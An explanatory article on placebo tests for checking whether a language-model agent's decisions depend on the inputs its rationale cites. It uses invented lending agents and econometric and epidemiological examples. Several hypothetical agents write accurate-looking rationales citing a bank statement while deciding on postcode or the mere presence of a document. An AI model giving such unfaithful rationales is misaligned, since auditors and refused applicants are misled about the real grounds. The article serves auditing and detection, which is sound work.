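# Placebo tests for whether an AI agent's decisions depend on the inputs it cites

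## What does it mean for a decision to depend on a cited input?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, uses tools to carry out a task. The agent gathers inputs by opening documents, querying databases or searching the web, and adds each result to the text the model works from. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) models this process as a sequence of parts, including retrieved memory, tool results and the agent's own intermediate notes. At the end the agent makes a decision and often writes a rationale, a short justification that cites some of the inputs as reasons.

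People who read a rationale that cites documents will normally assume that those documents mattered to the decision. That can be false even if every sentence in the rationale is true. One way to check is a placebo test, in which the tester replaces the cited input with one that has the same form but no information about the case, and sees whether the decisions change. Economists and epidemiologists use tests with the same logic on their own data. To run one on an agent, the tester must first define exactly what it means for an input to matter.

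Suppose a lender uses an agent to decide on personal loans. An applicant asks for a loan with repayments of £700 a month, and the lender's policy requires an income of at least four times the repayment. The file contains an application form with the applicant's postcode, a credit report and a bank statement. The agent approves the loan and writes that the bank statement shows a regular salary of £3,200 a month, above the £2,800 that the policy requires.

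This agent is invented, but TD, a Canadian-American bank, already uses something close to it. Crosman (2026) reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* that the bank's agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. According to Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending*, it also calculates clients' income, checks figures against policy requirements and writes summary memos for underwriters. The invented agent also makes the decision.

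### Support, influence and reporting

People often confuse three questions when they ask whether a citation is good. If an agent cites a bank statement as evidence of a £3,200 salary, they could be asking whether the statement shows that salary, whether it influenced the decision, or whether the agent's rationale accurately describes what influenced the decision.

Support is the easiest to check, because a checker can compare the rationale with the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this citation correctness. For a citation to be faithful, the document must also have been among the model's retrieved sources and have had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may know from training that it is Berlin, give that answer, and then attach a document that happens to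 agree. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the document did not affect the answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, put the contrast as one between "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" The distinction is a little older than either paper. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separated sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it, although the contributing sources they had in mind were mostly training data. An agent's cited inputs are part of the text in front of the model during the run, which makes them far easier to change.

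Whether a cited input supports a decision is separate from whether it influenced that decision. An agent might misread a salary of £2,300 as £3,200 and approve the loan for that reason. Its citation is then incorrect, even though the salary statement drove the decision. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) are concerned with the opposite case, in which a model can cite a real and accurate legal authority that its verdict does not depend on.

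Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define the faithfulness of an explanation as the extent to which it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. By that standard, a rationale can mislead by omission. If the lending agent's decision depends on both the statement and the postcode, a rationale that mentions only the statement is misleading, even though the statement did influence the decision. Testing only the statement would not reveal the postcode's influence.

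### A definition of dependence

Let Y be the decision, E the cited input and X everything else in the case. In the lending example, Y is "approve" or "refuse", E is the bank statement, and X covers the instructions, the application form, the credit report, and the model with its settings. X excludes the notes the agent writes after reading the statement, because the statement may affect the decision through them.

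In a case x, the decision depends on the cited input if there are two versions of that input, e and e′, such that for some decision y

P(Y = y | X = x, E = e) ≠ P(Y = y | X = x, E = e′).

The gap between the two probabilities measures how strongly the decision depends on the input for that pair of versions. If an agent approves with probability 0.96 when the statement shows £3,200 and 0.05 when it shows £1,900, the gap is 91 percentage points.

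Estimating these probabilities from the lender's records, by comparing approval rates for applicants with strong and weak statements, can give badly wrong answers. Suppose there are 200 past applications, half from a rich postcode and half from a poor one. In the rich postcode, 90 of the 100 applicants have strong statements; in the poor one, 10 do. An agent that approves everybody from the rich postcode and nobody else will approve 90 of the 100 applicants with strong statements and 10 of the 100 with weak ones. That is an 80-point gap, even though the agent would have made the same decisions whatever the statements contained. Comparing applicants within a postcode would remove the gap, but the auditor would have to suspect the postcode first, and applicants in the same postcode still differ in other ways.

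The definition therefore concerns a single file in which only the statement changes. Statisticians write do(E = e) to show that someone has set the input rather than observed it. This comparison is much easier to make with software than with a human loan officer, who would remember the file the second time.

Whether a decision depends on an input can vary from case to case. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benefit that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse an approval for an applicant with a job, but it changes nothing for an applicant without one, who is refused either way. The paper calls a piece of evidence decision-critical if some permitted edit to it, with the rules and the other evidence fixed, can change the decision that the rules require. An agent's decision depends on the evidence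 if such an edit can change the decision that the agent actually makes. An agent may therefore ignore evidence that is decision-critical, and an auditor would want to find such cases.

An unchanged decision is informative only if the two versions of the input differ in a way that should affect the outcome. Changing the salary from £3,200 to £3,300 shouldn't change even a perfectly attentive agent's decision, because both figures clear the threshold.

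The definition uses probabilities because the same agent can give different answers to the same file. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always produce the most likely token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, but the output can still vary with how the server batches requests, according to *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026). Some models, including GPT-5, do not let the user set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes. If an agent approves a given file with probability 0.9, and its runs are independent, two runs on the identical file will disagree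 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. One changed decision after one changed statement is therefore weak evidence that the decision depended on the statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) conclude in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that anyone who edits an input and counts changed outputs should also report what happens without the edit.

### Four agents that write the same rationale

Suppose four lending agents each receive the file described above, approve the loan, and explain that the bank statement shows a salary of £3,200. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and the salary on the statement is the only part of the file that changes.

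| Agent | What settles the decision | Probability of approval, salary £3,200 | Probability of approval, salary £1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement reader | The income on the bank statement | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Postcode agent | The applicant's postcode | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Attachment agent | Whether the file contains any bank statement | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Credit-report agent | A sound bank statement or a sound credit report, either of which is enough | 0.96 | 0.96 |

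Only the statement reader's decision depends on the content of the statement in this case. The other three agents ignore the fall in income for different reasons, and telling them apart would require other changes to the file.

The attachment agent responds to the presence of a statement, since it would refuse the loan without one, but it ignores what the statement contains. It would make the same decision if the file held a blank form or a stranger's statement instead. This is a presentation effect, a change in decisions that comes from the presence or look of evidence, and it does not count as dependence on content.

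The credit-report agent is the hardest to judge. It may have read the statement carefully and found it sufficient, but the applicant's credit report is also sound, so it would have approved the loan anyway. If the credit report were bad, its decision would depend on the statement just as the statement reader's does. The agent's rationale is accurate if citing the statement means that it was enough for approval, but not if it means that a worse statement would have changed the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves choices like this open, and that the setting in which people use an explanation has to justify them. Dependence concerns whether a worse statement would have changed the decision, so a finding of no dependence does not show that the agent did anything wrong.

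### Why the tester has to change the inputs

Reading the rationale more closely will not distinguish these agents, because the model had access to the whole file when it wrote the rationale. The postcode agent can correctly copy the salary from a statement that played no part in its decision. Khan and Bhuyan write that with citations like this, "nothing on the surface goes wrong". Asking the agent what it relied on produces more text with the same weakness.

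A log of the agent's actions is better evidence, but while it can show that the agent opened the bank statement, it can't show that the decision depended on it. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data to their root cause, acknowledges that an agent can inspect evidence without its diagnosis depending on it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) similarly notes that recorded runs of tool-using agents show what evidence was available before an action, but not how sensitive the agent was to it.

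Accuracy doesn't reliably distinguish the agents either. Suppose a broker screens applicants so well that 96 of every 100 files reaching the lender deserve approval, and every file contains a bank statement. The attachment agent approves all 100 and is right 96 times. The statement reader gets the same score if it misjudges four files, and the postcode agent can match them both if addresses track incomes closely enough. If the broker became careless, the agents' accuracy would start to differ, but the lender would see this only after making bad loans.

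The remaining option is to change the statement, hold the rest of the file fixed, and compare the decisions over repeated runs. If the agent's decisions reliably follow the salary on the statement, the statement influences them, however the model processes it internally. Van Dort and Heuss would object that this test is not enough. They hold that input and output behaviour alone cannot reveal faithfulness, because a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from a document or from memory, and they conclude that researchers must examine the model's internal computation. They are clearly right about a single run, and their objection also holds when the decisions do not change with the statement. The credit-report agent may have processed the whole statement, and changing the statement alone would never show it.

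### What an auditor or a user stands to lose

An underwriter who receives the agent's memo will probably check it by looking up the salary, and sign off when the figure matches. If the postcode agent wrote the memo, this check confirms the salary but doesn't reveal that the decision was based on the postcode. Many readers will not check even that much, and *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, found that citations can raise readers' trust in an answer even if they are random.

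The practical danger depends on which agent the lender has. The attachment agent is easy to defraud because any statement satisfies it. The postcode agent will refuse well-paid applicants who live in the wrong place, however good their statements are. The credit-report agent may pose little risk to the lender, but it can still mislead the people it refuses. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing with assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. If the explanation mentions only the assets, the family can bring them under the limit, apply again, and be refused again because of the home.

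In the United States, lenders are also legally required to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation from the federal consumer-finance regulator, requires the disclosed reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If a person makes the judgment, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person "actually reviewed". A language-model agent does not fit neatly into either category, and which one applies could matter, because a postcode agent that opened the bank statement has arguably reviewed it, even though no figure in the statement could have changed the outcome.

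## What makes a placebo test informative in econometrics?

A lender can run its agent twice on one file, changing only the bank statement. Social scientists can rarely run this kind of experiment. They cannot rerun an election without television, for example, so they compare places or people that already differ. Such comparisons can mislead in the same way as the lender's records, where applicants with strong bank statements also tended to live in the rich postcode. Placebo tests are one way to check for this problem.

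Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, define a placebo test as a check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold, but might be present if they fail in some relevant way. The name comes from medicine, where a placebo was first a useless remedy given to reassure patients, and later the inert pill in a drug trial. Eggers et al. found no articles that mentioned placebo tests in seven leading political science journals before 2009, and more than 50 in 2021 alone.

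### Changing the outcome, the treatment or the population

A researcher's core analysis estimates the effect of a treatment on an outcome in a population. The placebo analysis repeats it with one of those three components replaced, so that the treatment should have no effect.

Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used all three kinds of replacement. They studied whether Russian television changed how Ukrainians voted in 2014. Russia's analogue signal crosses the border, and because of the terrain, some Ukrainian settlements receive it well while their neighbours receive nothing. Precincts with better reception of Russian news gave more votes to pro-Russian parties. The comparison controlled for each precinct's district and its distance from Russia, and assumed that any remaining differences in reception were unrelated to how people would have voted anyway.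 If Russia had placed its transmitters to reach areas that already sympathised with it, Peisakhin and Rozenas would have mistaken that existing sympathy for an effect of television.

The placebo test replaced votes with characteristics that the precincts had before the broadcasts, such as the share of Russian speakers, which the broadcasts could not have changed. If reception were better where more people spoke Russian, even after controlling for district and distance, that would suggest that the signal tended to be stronger in places with closer ties to Russia.

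The placebo treatment was reception of Russian sports and entertainment broadcasts, which came from different transmitters. If sport doesn't change votes but both sets of transmitters tend to serve areas sympathetic to Russia, precincts with good sports reception should also have leaned towards pro-Russian parties, but they did not.

The placebo population was survey respondents who had satellite television and so did not rely on the signal from the ground. Among them, the quality of the news signal was unrelated to support for Russia.

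Placebo outcomes are more common than placebo treatments or placebo populations. Eggers and colleagues list 110 placebo tests from four political science journals in their *Supporting Information for "Placebo Tests for Causal Inference"*. Of these, 64 changed the outcome, 34 the treatment and 12 the population.

A placebo treatment is often correlated with the real one, which can make a sound study fail the test. Precincts with good sports reception may also have good news reception, for reasons that don't bias the study. If news changes votes, sports reception will then be correlated with pro-Russian voting too. The test should therefore hold news reception fixed and check whether sports reception still predicts votes. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, give an example from Nunn and Qian's study of whether American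 food aid causes conflict. The study relied on changes in American wheat production, which affect how much aid the country sends. Orange production depends on similar weather, but oranges are not food aid, so orange production should not predict conflict once wheat production is held fixed. Nunn and Qian controlled for wheat production and found no sign of a link. In a survey of highly cited economics papers, Danieli and colleagues found that only 24% of those with this kind of test reported controlling for the original variable.

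Holding news reception fixed can also let the test detect political targeting that affected only the news transmitters. Suppose Russia aimed its news transmitters at sympathisers but placed its sports transmitters without regard to politics. Take two precincts with equally good news reception, only one of which has good sports reception. The precinct with poor sports reception is less likely to have the ordinary features that attract both kinds of transmitter, so it is more likely to owe its news signal to political targeting. Poor sports reception would then be associated with pro-Russian voting, which the test could detect.

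### What the placebo analysis must share with the core analysis

An estimate from the core analysis is the sum of three parts:

δ̂ = δ + b + ε

Here δ is the true average effect of the treatment. The bias, b, is how far off the estimate would be on average if the researcher repeated the study many times, and ε is sampling error, which comes from the particular sample drawn. The researcher sees only the sum of the three. If good reception were associated with an 8-percentage-point higher vote share for pro-Russian parties (an invented figure), the whole difference could be due to television or to bias.

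The placebo estimate has the same three parts:

δ̂ₚ = δₚ + bₚ + εₚ

For the test to detect bias, the treatment must have no average effect in the placebo analysis, so δₚ = 0. The placebo analysis must also have the core analysis's flaws and no others, so that bₚ = 0 exactly when b = 0. The placebo estimate is then bₚ + εₚ, and a value too large to be sampling error is evidence of bias. The two biases don't need to have the same size or sign.

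These requirements pull against each other. The replacement has to be different enough to remove the effect, but similar enough to keep the flaw.

A placebo test assumes that the treatment does not affect the placebo outcome, and researchers can easily be wrong about this. Several studies of air pollution used hospital admissions for non-respiratory problems as a placebo outcome. Danieli and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Guidetti, Pereda and Severnini, which found that pollution increases these admissions too, because a surge of respiratory patients congests hospitals. A sound study of air pollution could therefore fail the test. An outcome measured before the treatment avoids this problem because later events cannot affect it.

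A placebo test is also uninformative if the suspected flaw would not occur in the placebo comparison. Chicago's public schools required pupils who scored below 2.75 in reading or mathematics to attend summer school. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, compared pupils near that threshold and estimated that the programme raised later mathematics scores by 0.18 standard deviations. Suppose a critic suspects that teachers altered scores to move favoured pupils over the threshold. A common placebo test repeats the comparison at another score, such as 4.0, where no rule applies. But teachers have no reason to move pupils past 4.0, so the test would probably pass whether or not they had altered scores near 2.75. Eggers and colleagues make this criticism of fake thresholds in general. They think using many fake thresholds is more useful for measuring how often the statistical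 method finds a jump that isn't there.

### How much a pass or a failure is worth

A placebo test fails when it finds a statistically significant effect, and passes when it doesn't. Let H₀ be the hypothesis that the assumptions of the core analysis hold, and H₁ the hypothesis that they fail in some specified way. Write p₀ for the probability that the test fails under H₀, and p₁ for the probability that it fails under H₁. If a researcher runs n independent tests with the same p₀ and p₁, and x of them fail, Bayes' rule gives the new odds in favour of the assumptions:

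Pr(H₀ | x failures) / Pr(H₁ | x failures) = [Pr(H₀) / Pr(H₁)] × [p₀ˣ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [p₁ˣ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

The first bracket on the right is the odds before the tests, and the rest is the factor by which the test results change those odds. With a single test, a pass multiplies the odds by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁) and a failure multiplies them by p₀/p₁. The test is informative only if p₁ is greater than p₀.

Researchers usually set p₀ at 0.05. If p₁ is 0.80, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the assumptions by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If p₁ is only 0.20, a pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.80 = 1.19. Someone who started with even odds would be 83% confident in the assumptions after a pass on the stronger test, and 54% confident after a pass on the weaker one. About nine independent passes on the weaker test would provide as much evidence as one pass on the stronger.

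A failure changes the odds more than a pass does. It divides them by 16 when p₁ is 0.80, and still divides them by 4 when p₁ is 0.20. Failing a weak test is therefore a warning, even though passing one means very little. The starting odds also matter. If an experimenter assigned treatments by flipping a coin, and the groups came out uneven in a way that a weighted coin would explain better, Eggers and colleagues would still believe the coin was fair, because weighting a coin seems impossible.

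The hard part is knowing p₁, which depends on how large the suspected bias is. Athey and Imbens illustrate this by comparing people who won large prizes in the Massachusetts lottery, averaging about $20,000 a year, with people who won small one-off prizes. The draw was random, but only half of those surveyed responded, and people buy tickets at different rates, so the groups might still have differed. Winning a large prize appeared to reduce later earnings by $5,740, with a standard error of $1,400. For the placebo test, they used earnings in the year before the lottery, which they call a pseudo-outcome. The estimate was a reduction of $530, with a standard error of $780, so the comparison passed the test.

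With that standard error, the test fails if the estimate is more than about $1,530 from zero. Suppose that any bias is the same size before and after the lottery, and that sampling error is normally distributed. The test would then fail almost every time if bias accounted for the whole $5,740 result, but only about 25% of the time if the bias were $1,000. The pass is therefore strong evidence that bias does not explain the entire effect, but weak evidence against a bias of $1,000.

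Athey and Imbens ran the same kind of test on a well-known dataset that compares job trainees with people from a general population survey, and the dataset failed. After adjusting for earlier earnings, they found that the trainees had earned about $900 less than the survey group in 1975, the placebo year, with a standard error of about $330. Because the groups already differed before the training, later gaps between them are poor evidence of its effect.

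Researchers often treat a pass as validation without considering p₁. An equivalence test would require them to show that the placebo estimate is close to zero, but it cannot make an imprecise estimate informative.

### Seven questions about one test

Eggers and colleagues turn these conditions into a checklist of seven questions. The table applies the checklist to the test with satellite owners, a test that is less secure than it first appears.

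| Question | Answer for the satellite owners |
|---|---|
| Which assumptions does the test probe? | That the signal has no link with prior sympathy for Russia, and affects votes only through people watching Russian news |
| Which violations are the most worrying? | Better reception in places that already favoured Russia |
| What did the researchers change? | The population |
| Why should the treatment have no effect? | Satellite owners do not rely on the ground signal, although some may seek out the programmes their neighbours watch |
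| Why would the core analysis's flaws appear here too? | Targeted transmitters would also reach satellite owners in sympathetic areas, but if these people are more mobile, the link between place and politics may be weaker, which lowers p₁ |
| Could the placebo analysis have flaws of its own? | Yes: satellite owners may be richer, and wealth could create differences that are absent among other viewers, which raises p₀ |
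| Is the estimate precise enough? | That depends on how many satellite owners the survey reached and how much their reception varies |

### When the standard errors are wrong

A study can mislead even if its estimates are right on average. If the estimates vary more than their standard errors imply, too many chance results will look like real effects. To detect this problem, researchers need to run many placebo analyses and count how often they find a significant effect.

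In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off New Jersey. Achen and Bartels argued that voters on the shore punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks in that November's election. They estimated that Wilson lost 3.2 percentage points in four beach counties, with a p-value of about .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred times. The calculation treats each county's unexplained swing as independent of the others. Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, doubted that assumption because coastal and inland counties are subject to different political shocks. If one piece of news can move all four beach counties at once, they provide much less evidence than four independent counties would.

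Fowler and Hall compared coastal and inland counties in 20 states between 1872 and 2012, using the 593 combinations of state and election without a shark attack. If the standard errors were right, about 30 of these comparisons (5%) should have been significant, but about 160 (27%) were.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that this placebo "would be better described as a well-known drug". They argued that we should expect the Texas coast to vote differently from inland Texas, and that finding other influences on coastal votes doesn't rule out an effect of the sharks. They are right that such an effect remains possible, but Fowler and Hall were testing the p-value. If coastal counties often swing together for other reasons, a p-value that ignores this will be too small.

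A better objection is that New Jersey in 1916 may have been unlike the other 593 cases. Eggers and colleagues point out that coastal and inland politics might have diverged often in the late twentieth century but not in Wilson's time. Achen and Bartels also chose four counties that depended on beach tourism, whereas Fowler and Hall's placebo cases include every county on the open ocean. Achen and Bartels add that Wilson's 1912 result, their baseline, predicts his 1916 result well in New Jersey and most of the Northeast, but not in much of the rest of the country. If they are right, the false-positive rate for New Jersey in 1916 could have been nearer to 5%.

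### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call a placebo test a negative control. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. If the result still appears, something else must be producing it.

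Lipsitch and colleagues distinguished negative-control outcomes, which the exposure under study does not cause, from negative-control exposures, which do not cause the outcome under study. Either kind of control must also share the sources of bias of the variable it replaces. Eggers and colleagues set out the same two requirements for placebo tests. Epidemiologists also change the population. *Role of placebo samples in observational studies* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether the drug ivacaftor improves lung function in people with cystic fibrosis. The study used lung function from before the drug's introduction as a negative-control outcome, and patients whose genotype made them ineligible for the drug as a placebo sample.

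Researchers have fairly systematic ways to find a control with no causal link. For drug safety, Bots and colleagues recommend checking that the product label doesn't list the side effect, that large studies have found no association, and that no case reports or animal experiments suggest one. Shared bias is harder to establish, and they describe it as an unverifiable assumption. They cite a review of 184 papers, of which 43.5% did not say which type of bias they were addressing and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it. Without that explanation, readers have little basis for judging whether p₁ is 0.80 or barely above 0.05.

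Even a well-chosen control can give a misleading result. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) notes that measurement error or missing data can produce a false association with the control even when the main comparison has no confounding. It also warns that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out, so that the test passes.

### Testing an assumption or relaxing it

A researcher with a good placebo variable can often use it to correct the estimate instead of testing it. Peisakhin and Rozenas could have controlled for the share of Russian speakers by comparing precincts where it was similar, instead of assuming that it was unrelated to reception. Eggers and colleagues give two reasons to reserve some variables for testing. If researchers control for every variable they have, they have none left to test whether the controls are sufficient. Also, a variable that doesn't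 affect votes is useless as a control, but it may still reveal a hidden cause that does.

With a placebo population, the alternative is to subtract one estimate from the other:

δ̂ − δ̂ₚ = δ + (b − bₚ) + (ε − εₚ)

Subtracting the placebo estimate from the main estimate gives the correct effect on average if the treatment has no effect in the placebo population and the two biases are equal. Suppose good reception is associated with 8 extra points for pro-Russian parties among viewers who rely on the ground signal, and 3 among satellite owners, the placebo population. A researcher who believes the biases are equal can report an effect of 5 points. One who believes only that bias in either group implies bias in the other can say that the 8 is suspect, but not what the right figure is. Ye and colleagues develop methods for the subtraction and show how to calculate a range of possible effects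 when the biases are not quite equal. The subtraction also adds the placebo estimate's sampling error, which can be large when the placebo sample is small.

Besides counting significant results, Fowler and Hall found that 32% of the placebo comparisons gave an estimate at least as large as New Jersey's. If the placebo cases show how much coastal and inland votes diverge by chance, the p-value for the effect of the shark attacks is .32, not .01. Epidemiologists do something similar when they use dozens of negative controls to recalibrate a p-value. A corrected p-value is more useful than a warning that the original is too small, but it requires chance differences in the placebo cases to be as large as those in New Jersey in 1916. Counting significant results requires only that the false-positive rate be too high in New Jersey if it is too high elsewhere. A researcher who sees both results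 before choosing between them could report whichever is more favourable, which is one reason Eggers and colleagues recommend registering placebo tests in advance.

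## How is a placebo test built for an AI agent?

Someone testing a lending agent can choose at random which bank statement goes into a file, so differences between applicants can't explain a change in the agent's decisions. Peisakhin and Rozenas could not randomize in this way because they could not move Russia's transmitters.

Replacing a statement can still change more than the salary. The agent may respond to the document's format, as the attachment agent does, or to its length or the statement's position in it. The model may have learned the answer in training, in which case the document adds nothing, or the agent's answer may have changed by chance. In the notation of the econometric test, δ is now the effect of the statement's content, b is the effect of whatever else changed with it, and ε is the randomness in the model's output.

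To separate δ from b, the tester needs a placebo that shares those other features with the real input. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, built one for a set of instructions that tell a coding model to try to prove its own programs wrong, as Karl Popper thought scientists should do with their theories. One prompt contained the full instructions, one kept only their headings, one replaced them with general programming advice of the same length, and one had no instructions. Comparing the headings-only prompt with the prompt that had no instructions measures the effect of structure. Comparing the full instructions with the headings alone measures the effect of the text under the headings, but İşcan warns that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the procedure from the effects of the terminology and the extra length.

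The typology that Eggers and colleagues use also applies to agents, with the cited input as the treatment, the decision as the outcome, and the set of cases as the population.

### Replacing the input

The nearest equivalent of a sugar pill is filler text as long as the material it replaces. The tester could keep the bank statement's letterhead and layout but replace the transactions with the bank's terms and conditions. An agent that reads the statement should treat this file as if the statement were missing, whereas an agent that only checks for an attachment would approve it. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used this kind of placebo to test whether explanations of an energy forecast affect a language model's judgments through their content or merely by being present.

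When an agent gathers its own evidence, the tester can replace the result of a tool call. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. When a search was meant to fail, the agent received a paragraph from another question's collection. The agents called these results useless at least 97% of the time. A sham result like this can therefore show what an agent does with evidence it can see is worthless, but not whether it would act on worthless evidence that looks sound.

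To test whether an agent uses the salary in a bank statement, the tester needs a donor swap, which replaces the statement with another person's. If the name on the replacement matches the file, the agent cannot tell that the salary is wrong. An agent that reads the statement will therefore use the wrong salary in its decision.

A donor has to look plausible in its new context. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether panels of market data lead models to attempt a prediction of whether an asset's price will rise. One placebo was a panel for a different asset. The mismatch was visible, so models that declined to predict might only have been reacting to it. Aggarwal then kept the asset's name and recent prices but replaced six technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date. The price had been moving in the same direction on that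 date, so nothing on the panel looked inconsistent. The most thorough version kept only the asset's name and took every number from another date.

A lender's tester would similarly change the name, account number and dates on the donor statement, and check that the running balance still adds up. If the application form also gives a salary, the tester has to decide whether to change that too. If the salary stays the same, the agent may refuse the loan because the two documents don't match. The agent would then be responding to the statement's content, but not in the way its rationale describes.

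The software that makes the swap can also go wrong. If it searches for a piece of text that doesn't match exactly, it may leave the file unchanged without reporting an error. The placebo file will then be a copy of the real one, and the agent will appear to ignore its evidence. The opposite problem is that the act of swapping can itself disturb the model. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), which replaces a model's internal record of one image with its record of another, checks for this by also swapping a record with itself. The lender's tester could do the same by passing the applicant's own statement through the swapping software. If decisions then change more often than they do in re-runs, the software is at fault.

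### Replacing the decision

In a placebo outcome test, the tester makes the usual change to the input but measures a decision that the change should not affect. Suppose the lending agent also records whether the scan of the applicant's passport is legible. The salary on the bank statement has no bearing on this. If a higher salary makes the agent more likely to record a blurred scan as legible, the statement is making the agent more lenient in general, and part of its effect on the loan decision may come from that leniency. The scan should be borderline, because even an easily swayed agent would probably accept a perfect scan and reject a black page.

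A tester who has only records of past decisions can use a related method from Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026). It applies to algorithms that produce a score, such as an applicant's predicted chance of doing well at law school. The score may mainly predict something else, such as race. Coston calls this an impermissible proxy and compares its role to a placebo's. Success at law school is hard to measure, so the method also needs permissible proxies, such as grades or passing the bar exam.

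The method first converts the score into a probability for each outcome separately, using data set aside for the purpose. It then calculates a loss for each person and outcome, which measures how far the probability was from what happened. Write L(Y₁), …, L(Yₘ) for the losses on the permissible proxies and L(Ỹ) for the loss on the impermissible one. The algorithm has the property that Coston wants to establish if

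E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j,

which means that it predicts every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. With a single permissible proxy, the test compares the two losses person by person. With several, it ranks the losses within each person and checks whether the impermissible proxy tends to be the worst predicted.

If the evidence is strong enough, the verdict is "discriminant". If not, it is "indiscriminant", which Coston treats as inconclusive, because the sample may just have been too small. This puts the burden of proof on the algorithm. An ordinary placebo test does the reverse, because a study with too little data will usually pass it.

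Coston tried the method on a model that predicts first-year law school grades from test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of four outcomes for 45.7% of people, but not for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A version trained to hide race did not pass the race test either.

The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. An uninformative score would convert to a 93% chance of being white for everybody, which is a good prediction for most of them, but to a 50% chance of above-median grades, which is a bad prediction for everybody. A useless model would therefore probably fail this test too. Coston's other figures are more persuasive because they don't depend on how common each group is. The model gives a randomly chosen white person a higher score than a randomly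 chosen non-white person 89% of the time, but it gives a person with above-median first-year grades a higher score than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The method could not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether someone is under 25. It also narrowly failed to establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, with a p-value of .0255 against a threshold of .025.

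To use the method on the lending agent, a tester could take past applicants whose repayment record is known, estimate each one's probability of approval from repeated runs, and compare how well that probability predicts repayment with how well it predicts postcode. The postcode agent should fail. But the method shows only what the decisions correlate with, so an agent that reads every statement carefully could also fail if incomes and postcodes are closely related. A tester who can change the files should do that instead.

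### Replacing the cases

A placebo population consists of cases in which the input carries no useful information. Aggarwal, for example, asked models whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. The answer is close to a coin flip, and Aggarwal balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time. The dates fell after the models' training data ended, so the data could not contain the answers. A panel of indicators can't help with such a question, so if models answer more often when shown one, the increase is a presentation effect.

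This reasoning fails if the input contains some information. Aggarwal also asked the models whether it would rain ten days later, and showed them a panel that included a forecast. Ten-day forecasts are slightly better than guessing, so a model that relied on one may have been behaving sensibly. Aggarwal therefore treats the weather questions as the weakest of the four sets.

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones. Aggarwal therefore added questions that could be answered from the same panels, such as whether a particular indicator was above 42.6. A model has to answer these and decline the others to show that it can tell them apart.

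The lender could test the agent on applicants under 18, whom it must refuse regardless of income. If adding an impressive bank statement gets some of them approved, the agent is responding to something other than the merits of the case. If none are approved, that is much weaker evidence that the agent judges on the merits, because the age rule is so simple that an agent might apply it correctly and still be swayed by the look of a statement in ordinary cases.

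### Inert edits and donor swaps

Donor swaps and inert edits are easy to confuse because both replace one version of an input with another. An inert edit, such as rewording the statement's small print, should not change the decision. A donor swap should change it if the agent reads the statement and the two salaries fall on opposite sides of the lender's threshold. A tester who confuses the two will misjudge a careful agent, calling it erratic when a donor swap changes its decision or concluding that it ignores its evidence when an inert edit does not.

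*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) used both kinds of change. Changing which documents an agent saw steered its decisions, but changing only their order did not, as one would expect if the agent responds to the documents' content.

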